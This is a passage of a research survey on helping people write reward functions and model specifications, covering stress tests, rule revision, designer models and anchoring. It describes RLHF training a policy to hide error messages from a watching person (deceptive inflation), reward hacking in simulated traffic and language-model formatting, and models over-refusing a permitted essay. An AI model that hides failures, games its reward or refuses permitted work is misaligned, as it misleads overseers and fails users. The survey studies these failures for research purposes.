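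The judges also disagreed with each other, with any two agreeing on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another held that leaving out established science broke the requirement to be factual. Whoever writes the rules could settle this by adding a sentence on whether such omissions break that requirement.

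### Models in place of candidate rewards

The trained models serve much the same purpose in this test as the candidate rewards in He and Dragan's search for driving scenes, since each model reflects one way to settle what the text leaves open. To avoid repetition, Zhang and colleagues select requests that differ widely in meaning, as well as being ones the models disagree on.

Like He and Dragan's search, the test also misses a mistake that every candidate makes. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that refusing broke the Model Spec's rules on presenting any point of view, although it seems to follow from the spec's emphasis on accuracy. A search for disagreement would have missed this request, but Zhang and colleagues found it because they also checked whether responses complied with the spec.

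Disagreement among models is a cruder signal than information gain because models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. One may be less capable or have had different training data, and clearer rules wouldn't remove that disagreement. Comparing models that share a specification reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. The stress test also doesn't include an estimate of what the specification's authors want, so it can't predict whether they would care about a particular gap, and it has no estimate to update after they fill one.

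### Whether anyone revised the text

Zhang and colleagues leave revising the specification to future work. No published study seems to have used their requests to rewrite a specification, retrained a model on the new version and measured whether the model's behaviour improved.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about the Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements. An earlier update, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), drew on outside feedback and the company's own research. OpenAI said then that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system from the previous May. It attributed most of the improvement to better training but said changes to the rules might explain some of it.

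*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test suite for how well models follow the Model Spec, which OpenAI continues to revise as new cases arise. Better compliance is weak evidence that a revision improved the document, because relaxing a rule that a model often breaks raises compliance even if the model behaves exactly as before. To isolate the effect of a revision, researchers would need to train one model on the old text and another on the new, then have people judge both models without reference to either version.

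*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that a constitution's authors revise it continually, marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. It simulates the committee that would make the decisions, but it too leaves repeated training runs to future work.

### Having a model repair the rules

He and colleagues (a different group from He and Dragan) measured how revising rules affects graders, using 56 rules adapted from an early version of Claude's constitution. They gave a grading model twelve ways of reading a rule, borrowed from legal interpretation, such as following its exact words or its broader purpose. For each conversation, they measured disagreement as the entropy of the twelve verdicts. An even split gives 1 bit, and one dissenting verdict gives about 0.41 bits.

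A smaller model then rewrote five of the rules that caused the most disagreement. In one version of the method, it proposed ten revisions per round for up to ten rounds, and the system kept the revision with the lowest entropy on a set of difficult conversations. The researchers tested the best results on 5,000 new conversations. The table shortens the rules:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
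|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
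| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty with a prohibition, although most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. A strict reader might fail a soup recipe under the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe clearly passes the new one. This difference probably explains much of the improvement. If a user defends slavery and the model replies without taking a position, the reply breaks the original rule but arguably satisfies the revision. He et al. acknowledge that rewriting can change a rule's meaning and that consistent judgements may still depart from what the rule's author intended.

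*MetaRubric* (2026) includes a check for this problem. One prompt has a model propose a change to a rubric item, and another has a model compare the new wording with the original. The reviewing model must reject any wording that weakens an unmet requirement or adds a new target, even if the change would make graders agree more. The torture revision might well fail this check. A person could also apply this check.

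In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of the technology company Cisco write rules for labelling harmful conversations. Models from different companies then apply the rules to real conversations. When the models disagree, software traces the problem to a section of the rules and drafts an edit. A person decides whether to accept, change or reject it. The system then repeats the test to check that the edit fixed the problem without causing others.

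They compared the resulting documents with one-paragraph definitions on conversations not used in the revisions. Two of the models disagreed about intent to harass in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given the paragraph, and in 0.4 when given the document. But the harassment document runs to over 300 lines, and people had supplied many of its rulings before the loop began, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edits. A series of narrow edits raised the harassment rules' F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65, which is better evidence of that effect. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a labeller misses harassment or flags harmless conversations.

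Berlin and Swanda warn that some of the proposed edits still mislead the people reviewing them, and they did not systematically measure the edits' quality. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times under the new rules. In most of the cases the researchers checked, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a person could decide the case only by adding their own judgment of how suspicious to be of the user. The study examined labels, so it doesn't show how a model trained on them would behave.

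A reviewer also needs to know whether a problem comes from the written rules. In *APTER* (2026), language models draft and refine rubric items, and experts examine cases where they disagree with the grading model. The experts decide whether the cause is a bad answer, a grading error, a flawed rubric or a defect in the criteria behind it, and each diagnosis leads to a different repair. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from comments that experts have written on documents. One model uses the current rubric to predict the comments, and another revises the rubric where the predictions are wrong. This could uncover a concern that experts raise in their comments but never thought to write down as a rule.

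*AMARIS* (2026) revises the rubric during training without human involvement. It leaves a fixed set of items unchanged and can lower the weight of basic tasks that the model has already mastered.

### Leading a non-expert through small decisions

All these methods begin with a draft. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn a person's vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website, into a product requirements document, which describes what the finished software should do.

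The assistant divides the request into a tree of topics under five headings: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements, business rules and user experience. It works through the tree one small topic at a time, mostly asking the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the assistant summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to match. When no topics remain, it writes the document.

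To measure success, the researchers prepared detailed documents for 37 cases based on real websites and treated each as the user's hidden intention. A language model that knew the intention played the user. Another model checked the assistant's document against the hidden one, and the alignment score is the share of the hidden requirements that it met:

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
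|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is for the tree over ordinary conversation with Gemini. The gain over Gemini's coding tool, which asked no questions, was 19%, and the equivalent gain for Claude was about 4%. Ordinary conversation did worse than no conversation with both models, so how the questions are structured seems to matter more than whether any are asked. In a smaller test on the core functions, closed questions alone raised the score by 4.7%, and a version that also updated the tree raised it by 11.7%.

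The websites Claude built from the documents also scored higher with the tree. A model judge gave them an average of 0.656, compared with 0.338 without any interaction. Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, penalising it whenever the user said they didn't care. This raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 when the reward included an expert-style evaluation.

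The test with a real user involved one person and ten cases. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, but this is weak evidence of how other people would fare. The simulated users had a complete intention from the start, whereas real people often change their criteria as they see examples. The main experiment therefore tests whether someone can communicate a known goal, as did the study by Ratner and colleagues, where participants could see the desired route. Zhou and colleagues warn that the assistant may build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal.

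A requirements document also can't serve as a reward on its own. It lists what a product should include but usually doesn't specify how much each requirement matters relative to the others, so it can't rank two websites that each miss a different one. A programmer or coding model following the document can fill in obvious omissions, such as the requirement that the site not lose people's recipes. But a reward has to score everything the system might do, and training will favour whatever scores well.

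The alignment score is close to a reward function, because it is a rubric built from the document's requirements. But it weights every requirement equally, so a site that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 0.95 whether the missing one is a colour scheme or password protection. To train a model on the document, a designer would still have to set the weights and add penalties for harmful behaviour that the requirements don't mention.

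## What must hold for help to produce a better reward

All of these methods improve a reward by much the same route. The assistant brings up a case where the draft fails, or an alternative that does better, and the designer sees the difference and responds. The response then has to lead to a reward that works in deployment. That follows only if five premises are true:

1. At least one of the rewards the designer could write gives the wanted behaviour in every environment.
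2. The cases the assistant can generate include the kinds that deployment will bring.
3. The designer notices a fault when the assistant shows it.
4. The designer answers roughly as the designer model predicts.
5. The behaviour seen in testing resembles what a stronger optimiser would do with the same reward.

Even without an assistant, a designer needs the right features, useful test cases, a realistic test policy and the ability to spot problems. If one of these is missing or flawed, an assistant helps less, but the designer is usually no worse off than without it. Only an assistant that interprets the designer's answers depends on a model of how the designer answers. If that model is wrong, the assistant can make things worse by turning sensible answers into a bad reward.

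### Some available reward works everywhere

He and Dragan assume that a single set of weights produces the desired behaviour in every development and deployment environment. The assumption fails if the features leave out something that matters, such as ice on the road.

If a designer notices the gap and adds a feature for ice, the assistant measures that feature in the behaviour each earlier proxy produced and recalculates its belief. As with Alice's lava, scenes without ice don't change its belief about the new weight. The assistant is then still very unsure about ice, so when it searches for informative scenes, it will tend to propose icy ones if the development set contains any.

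If nobody notices the gap, the designer's answers may start to conflict. Suppose the designer sees the car skid on an icy road and writes a reward that makes it drive slowly, then writes one for a dry road that makes it drive fast. An assistant with only two candidates, "prefers slow" and "prefers fast", might assume the designer follows the true one 90% of the time. After six icy scenes and six dry ones, it again gives each candidate a 50% probability, and it treats half the answers as mistakes.

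The assistant could detect that something is wrong. A designer who followed either candidate with 90% reliability would contradict it six or more times in only about one in 1,850 series of twelve. But the calculation doesn't identify the cause. A feature may be missing, the designer may be less reliable than the assistant assumes, or they may have changed their mind about what they want.

Often there is no conflict to detect. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. The proxy counted public health and economic health but ignored political cost. The larger policy tightened the rules early and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, so a designer who looked only at those two measures would have been pleased. But people saw little reason for strict rules before there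 were visible signs such as busy intensive care wards, so the policy might have caused unrest.

Adding features therefore works as a repair only when someone has already seen the problem.

### The assistant can generate the cases that matter

He and Dragan note in a footnote that their method works best when the development set is vast and includes every scenario the robot will face in deployment. If deployment differs drastically from that set, the robot may fail in ways that nobody anticipated. They also list realistic distributions of environments as an open problem for the field.

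In the experiments, the deployment scenes differed only mildly from the development scenes. Only the starting positions changed, and no choice of starting positions can produce a driver who brakes suddenly. The lower measured regret therefore shows that the reward worked on a different mixture of familiar scenes, but not how it would work with a new kind of road user.

The usual reply is that the assistant only needs scenes that force the same trade-offs as deployment, not copies of deployment scenes. A designer who has balanced speed against distance in steady traffic may not need to do it again for traffic that stops and starts. Recent work gives this some support. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) selects environments and examples of feedback together, so that each environment adds information the others don't. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns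 a reward from several kinds of feedback at once, tested learned rewards after making the results of actions more random in a gridworld and changing the arm's structure in Acrobot, a simulation in which a jointed arm has to swing itself upright. Rewards from combined feedback held up better than most rewards from a single kind.

Even so, those were changes the researchers had thought of and could simulate. The reply also depends on the features capturing what matters. If sudden braking matters for a reason that distance and speed don't capture, practice in steady traffic won't teach the assistant about it.

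### The designer notices the fault

Finding an edge case doesn't help if the designer watches it and sees no problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people judge behaviour from an incomplete view. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of behaviours and a program learns a reward from their choices.

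In one example, an AI system installs software while a person reads the log. The system can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log never mentions a package, the person can't tell whether the system skipped it or hid the error from a failed installation.

A calculation with invented values shows the effect. A successful installation is worth 6, and skipping it is worth 0. A failure with an error message is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because nobody knows to repair it. Installation succeeds half the time, and success always appears in the log. A person who sees a log with neither a success nor an error message considers a hidden failure and a skipped installation equally likely, so they value that log at 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 0 = −1.5, which is higher than the −2 they give to an error message.

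| Policy | True return | Return as the person judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on this person's judgements produces a policy that hides errors. It would produce the honest policy only if the person thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. People overestimate the trained policy more than they would the truly best one, so it scores higher. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which a policy gives up true return to stop people underestimating it. For example, a system might fill the log with detail the person would rather not read, because a suspicious person takes silence to mean that no work was done. They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly best,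 and the truly best policy isn't best according to RLHF, the chosen policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person judging them.

Similarly, a reward designer who watches a video of the robot that scratched a patient's itch can't see how hard the robot pressed. An assistant that uses the designer model would take the designer's silence as approval, so a fault the designer can't see would make the assistant more confident in a bad reward.

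One remedy is to include the person's limited view in the calculation. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen a wrong policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the chosen policy still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppresses messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal that the person values these two outcomes differently. They also prove that where no such ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the person's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns.

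Designers who test in a simulator have a simpler remedy. The simulator records everything, so they can display contact forces and error messages beside the video. But someone has to suspect that force matters before choosing to display it.

Lang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of what happened or had little time. No later study seems to have measured how often reward designers miss a fault in a scene that an assistant shows them. The experts in He and Dragan's study gave the proposed scenes poor ratings, so they evidently noticed many faults, but nobody could count the faults they missed because the true reward was unknown.

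### The designer answers as the model predicts

To interpret a designer's answer, an assistant has to assume which other answers the designer could have given. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

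A person's choice set is the set of options they actually chose from. The assistant has to guess this set for demonstrations and written rewards. Its guess for written rewards is likely to be far too large, since the Lunar Lander participants tried only about 50 of the millions of rewards they could have written.

Suppose a car can take a short icy road in 2 minutes or a dry detour in 6. Each minute lowers the reward by 1, and the assistant thinks the ice weight is equally likely to be −10, its true value, or 0. When the designer worked on this scene, the software had no ice feature and every reward they could write sent the car down the icy road. The assistant can't learn anything about the ice weight from the reward they chose, so it should still give each value a 50% chance.

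The designer later adds an ice feature, and the assistant recalculates. He and Dragan's formula for this step compares each old proxy with every reward the designer could write now, including those with an ice weight. With β = 1, it gives these probabilities for the old choice:

- if ice is worth −10: e⁻¹² / (e⁻¹² + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.25%
- if ice is worth 0: e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶) ≈ 98.2%

The assistant's probability that ice is harmful falls from 50% to about 0.25%. It is now almost certain that ice is harmless, which is false, even though the designer has made no mistake.

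Suppose the designer added the feature because of a second scene with the same two roads, and wrote a reward there that sends the car round. This answer alone would raise the belief in harmful ice to 98%, but combined with the misread first answer, it leaves the belief at 12%. The same would happen if the feature had been there from the start but the designer's screen hadn't shown the ice.

A lower β limits the damage. With β = 0.1, the first answer leaves the belief at 37% instead of 0.25%, but the assistant also learns less from good answers. A better fix is to compare each old proxy only with the rewards the designer could have written at the time.

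Freedman and colleagues tested different kinds of wrong choice set in four gridworlds. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they knew of, and a robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from a different set of routes. The regret in the table is relative to the same robot with the right choice set, so a negative value means the error happened to help.

| Routes the robot assumed | Did the person have the best route? | Mean regret |
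|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad outcomes, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person took the least bad of several poor routes, but the robot compared it only with better ones, so it concluded that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

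Freedman and colleagues suggest that an assistant should err towards assuming too many options, which makes such reversals less likely. If the person had at least two real options, a larger assumed set will normally include something worse than what they chose. That protection disappears when all their options lead to the same behaviour, as on the icy road. Freedman and colleagues also point out that if someone gives an answer the assistant considered impossible, the assistant's choice set is wrong and it should fall back on a safe policy.

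When the designer picks from a short list, as in Mindermann and colleagues' method, the assistant can mostly avoid guessing which options the designer considered. The designer may still overlook an option, but the assistant has a record of the ones it offered.

The rest of the designer model can be wrong too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies programs that infer a reward from observed behaviour. It proves that if the program is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, or about how the world responds to actions, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one and may be almost unrelated to it.

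Reward shaping helps to explain why. A shaping term built for one discount factor changes nothing at that factor, but at another it leaves a remainder:

(γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(next state)

If the two factors are 0.99 and 0.989 and the potential of some state is 100,000, the remainder is 100 every time the system enters that state. A program that assumes 0.99 can't infer from the person's behaviour whether such a term belongs in the reward.

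An error in β, by contrast, does no harm in their setting. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) had treated two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. A person with β = 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling a reward doesn't change the ranking. The error is harmless when data is unlimited and the inferred reward can take any scale, but β matters a great deal when there are only a few answers and the candidate rewards are fixed, as the icy road example shows.

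These proofs concern the worst case. An assistant that considers only reward functions with a few features and bounded weights may have no candidate with a potential of 100,000. Skalse and Abate suggest a restriction of this kind, as long as the true reward stays in the set. The designer and the assistant can also share a simulator and a discount factor, which removes two sources of error when the designer writes rewards and watches the results.

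Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a huge error in the reward, but their construction places the person's quirks at exactly the actions the program observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a further condition they get a reassuring bound:

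expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The constant c measures how sharply the person's behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in tests on gridworlds and Lunar Lander, which used both simulated biases and real people's demonstrations.

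Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to verify and that the bound measures the wrong distance. For example, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are nearly equal but lead to opposite behaviour. The objection is sound, so the bound can't serve as a safety guarantee. The experiments still suggest that ordinary biases are less harmful than the worst case.

The kind of bias also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming a person was noisily rational made the inference far worse than the irrationality itself did. A simulated person who looked only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further away, and the program inferred that they valued the two about equally. Most participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study were short-sighted in a similar way.

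Random mistakes do less damage than a consistent bias. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a driving agent that learned from 500 comparisons between pairs of clips and people's reasons for their choices. The researchers randomly changed some of the choices where the car stayed on the road in both clips. The agent still stayed off the grass reasonably well with up to 10% of these choices changed, but not with more than 15% changed. In *MAVRL*, combining several kinds of feedback made up for most cases where the program misread one kind. This is a reason to let designers comment on behaviour as well as write rewards, since the same mistake is less likely to affect both.

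### A stronger optimiser behaves the same way

A designer approves a reward after watching what one policy does with it. A stronger optimiser is a concern unless the team deploys that exact policy and never retrains it. Teams often keep the reward and train a larger network on it, train for longer, or let the system keep learning after deployment.

Pan and colleagues gave the classic demonstration of the risk in 2022. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They made the policies more capable, mainly by using larger networks, and measured both the proxy and the true reward. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as capability rose. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the network passed a certain size.

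In one task, cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller policies let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped the merging cars. Suppose ten cars on the motorway travel at 20 metres per second while one merges at 15, for an average of 19.5. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.7, even though the stopped car never arrives.

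A designer watching the smaller policies would have seen no hint of this. Comparing the two rewards on sample drives would not have been a reliable warning either, because in most of the tasks the rewards rose and fell together even when the trained policy exploited the gap between them. A high TAC on recordings from weak policies has the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that a reward has to be reliable in the situations optimisation will lead to, as well as on the examples people have already judged.

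The count of five depends partly on what the researchers took the true reward to be. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was cost. At their prices, avoiding one emergency visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger policy spent more on insulin than it saved on emergency visits. A patient with good insurance might still prefer that policy. More capability didn't always hurt. In Riverraid, more capable agents that had learned to survive without shooting also scored more points.

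*R²PO* (2026) reports a case from language-model training. The reward checked only that an answer contained the required markers around its reasoning and conclusion, while the final evaluation allowed each marker just once. During training, the model began adding extra blocks of reasoning. The share of badly formatted answers rose from 0.125% at the first measurement to 2.75%, 6.875% and finally 46.625%. A designer who read 100 answers at the first measurement would have had an 88% chance of finding nothing wrong. This fault was trivial and grew in stages, so it is weaker evidence of sudden change than the traffic case, but it shows that a designer's approval early in training can give very little assurance about later behavior.

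One response is to keep asking people for feedback as the policy improves. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a loop that trains the reward on all the human feedback so far, trains a policy on that reward, and shows people what the policy does, so that their next feedback is about the behaviour optimisation currently favours. People then see a loophole soon after the policy begins to exploit it, which is early enough in a simulator but may be too late after deployment.

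### What a team can check before deployment

The premise about the optimiser's strength is the easiest to test. A team can train policies of several sizes on the final reward, continue well past the planned stopping point, and check the results at each stage. If the world is small enough, the team can calculate a near-optimal policy directly, as Booth and colleagues did. This also guards against a reward that suits only one algorithm. Automatic detectors are a weaker check. Pan and colleagues tried three that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each did well on some tasks, but on at least one task it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

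A team can test whether designers notice faults by planting some. If designers catch 17 of 20 rewards with known faults, they probably miss some real faults too, and the three they missed may show what the display leaves out. The planted faults have to include some that are hard to see, or the test will overstate how well designers catch real ones.

To fit and test the designer model, the team needs people who are working towards a known goal, like the participants who matched a displayed route in the studies by Ratner and colleagues. The team can fit β to some of these people's answers, check how well the fitted model predicts the rest, and ask them which alternatives they considered. During the real project, answers that no candidate reward function explains are a sign to stop and look for the cause.

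Coverage is harder to check, because the team needs scenes that its own generator didn't produce. The best source is recordings from where the system will be used. If the system handles 300 randomly chosen recorded scenes without a visible fault, the team can be 95% confident that such faults occur in fewer than 1% of scenes like those. This estimate doesn't cover conditions missing from the recordings, such as the first winter after deployment.

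No test can confirm that the features are complete, so a team can only look for evidence that they aren't, such as conflicting answers or a complaint about behaviour that scores well. Passengers, patients and other people the system will affect are good reviewers because they may object to something nobody on the team thought to measure.

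## How the form of help changes what designers ask for

Recorded scenes and planted faults can show whether a reward produces the behaviour a designer asked for, but not whether a different form of help from the assistant would have led the designer to ask for something else.

Suppose a designer watches a simulated car pass within half a metre of a cyclist and raises the penalty for closeness. The clip informed the designer, who would probably have made the same change after reading a log of distances. Another designer starts from a language model's draft with a closeness weight of 0.3 and keeps it, but would have kept 0.6 if the draft had contained that instead. The draft steered this designer. Steering is a change in the final reward that comes from the form of the help rather than from anything the designer learned about the system's behaviour.

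In principle, we can separate steering from informing by changing how the assistant presents the same facts. If the designer then ends up with a different reward, the difference is due to steering.

Steering can improve a reward. In the gridworld study by Ratner and colleagues, people wrote rewards that led to lower regret when they worked on the same maps one at a time instead of all together. But Ratner and colleagues could tell that this was an improvement only because they knew the true reward, which a real team doesn't.

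### A vivid but rare failure

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose that in one of 1,000 development scenes, a car passes dangerously close to a van just as the van's driver steps out. A higher penalty for closeness would prevent this, but it would also make the car wait ten seconds behind stationary vehicles in 300 other scenes. An assistant that searches for edge cases shows the designer the van scene, and the designer raises the penalty.

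If all the scenes are equally common, the new reward adds 50 minutes of waiting for each near miss it prevents. Some designers would accept this and keep the higher penalty, having learned something from the clip and acted on it. The clip was accurate, but it gave a false impression of how often the failure happens. If a designer lowers the penalty again after seeing the figure, the choice of clip had steered them, because they had thought the failure was common or hadn't considered the extra waiting.

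The weight should reflect only how bad a near miss is, because maximising expected return already accounts for how likely one is. A designer who raises the weight because near misses seem frequent counts their frequency twice.

This risk comes with any search for edge cases, since the scenes it finds are unrepresentative by design. The experts who worked with He and Dragan produced rewards with fewer violations when the scenes were chosen by information gain. This is mildly reassuring because one of the seven tests was for driving too slowly, but a car can stay above the minimum speed and still be slower than its designer would like. No study seems to have measured whether reward designers overcorrect.

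The nearest evidence comes from people who test language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which inexperienced users threw out potentially good prompts after a single failure, although their software supported systematic testing. In another study it cites, people's estimates of an AI system's accuracy varied greatly with the kind of error it made, such as false alarms or misses, although its actual accuracy was the same. An assistant could reduce these effects on designers by showing how often each failure occurs and how the proposed fix changes behavior in ordinary scenes.

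### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues also ran their own study, which shows how much people's standards can depend on the cases they happen to see. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
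2. GPT-4 writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a grading model.
3. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample answers as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the version that agrees best with the developer's marks.

If c is the share of bad answers that a check catches and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, the agreement is

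alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

A set of checks that catches 73% of the bad answers and wrongly fails 39% of the good ones scores 0.66. Like the TAC, the score uses the person's judgements as the standard.

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the task, GPT-3.5 had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets, without listing hashtags.

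The practitioners needed criteria to mark the answers, but they worked out those criteria by marking, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they required only most of the items in an answer to be proper nouns.

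Another participant noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule against hashtags was for. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. The tool produced the same check for two others, which searched for the # character. This suited one of them, who was happy for the answer to include Nike. The other wanted the model to ignore Nike if it appeared only as a hashtag, but didn't realize this until after marking several answers.

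The hashtag case looks like informing, because the participant found a case the rule didn't cover and decided what the rule should mean there. The change to the proper-noun rule is harder to judge. The participants may have realised that a single stray item does no harm, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 could manage. If they lowered their standard, they would have ended up with a stricter rule had the model been better. Similarly, a reward designer who watches a hundred clumsy landings may come to accept one that is only slightly better.

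The order in which at least one participant saw the answers affected their judgements. That participant twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants' criteria would stop changing with more time, because participants were adapting them to the answers they saw, and new answers would keep arriving. They compare this to the way courts keep refining legal standards as new cases come in. Their study can't settle the question, because it had nine participants, one short session and no group that saw answers from a different model.

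Drift can also mislead an assistant that infers a fixed true reward. Suppose it is choosing between a strict and a lenient standard, and assumes that each answer is right 90% of the time. The designer gives ten strict answers, changes their mind, and gives five lenient ones. The assistant's odds still favour the strict standard by about 59,000 to 1 (9⁵), and five more lenient answers would only make them even. A designer who changes a criterion should therefore be able to revise earlier answers, as several EvalGen users did with their marks.

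### The options on the menu

No experiment seems to have given reward designers different lists of rewards and compared what they ended up wanting. EvalGen offers some indirect evidence. Its participants typically deleted some of the suggested criteria and added one or two of their own. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted, and one said the list cured their writer's block.

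Participants also usually accepted the tool's choice between code and a grading model, even in the rare cases where that choice made no sense, such as asking a language model to count words. They seem to have accepted it because it was the default. But we can't tell whether the tool's suggested criteria matched what participants already wanted or replaced it, because everyone in the study used the suggestions.

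A menu can also remind people of preferences they already have. If Alice, who was choosing flights, sees a reward that penalises red-eyes, she may remember that she hates them and add the penalty to her own reward. She has learned nothing new about the program. But a note from a friend or a bad night's sleep would have had the same effect, so the change doesn't depend on the menu's form, and it would be odd to call it steering. "Steering" would be a better word if she added a penalty for window seats only because the menu contained one.

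### Anchoring on a draft

People tend to stay close to a starting point they are given, even when they are free to leave it. Psychologists call this anchoring. No study seems to have measured it for drafts of reward functions, but several have measured it for drafts of text.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals. A language model then wrote a paragraph for each view, which the participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were very small. Some paragraphs may already have been accurate, since the model worked from the participants' own ratings, notes or text. But a reward designer who asks a language model for a draft may be just as willing to leave it unchanged.

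*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slanted suggestions change what people write. 1,506 Americans were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good in one group and bad in the other. Independent judges then labelled each sentence.

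People who wrote with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good. The critical model had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, because the fastest writers shifted by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those who took four to six minutes shifted by 0.20. Participants still wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text.

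The effect also appeared in a survey after the writing task, in which 45% of those who had used the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the model called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

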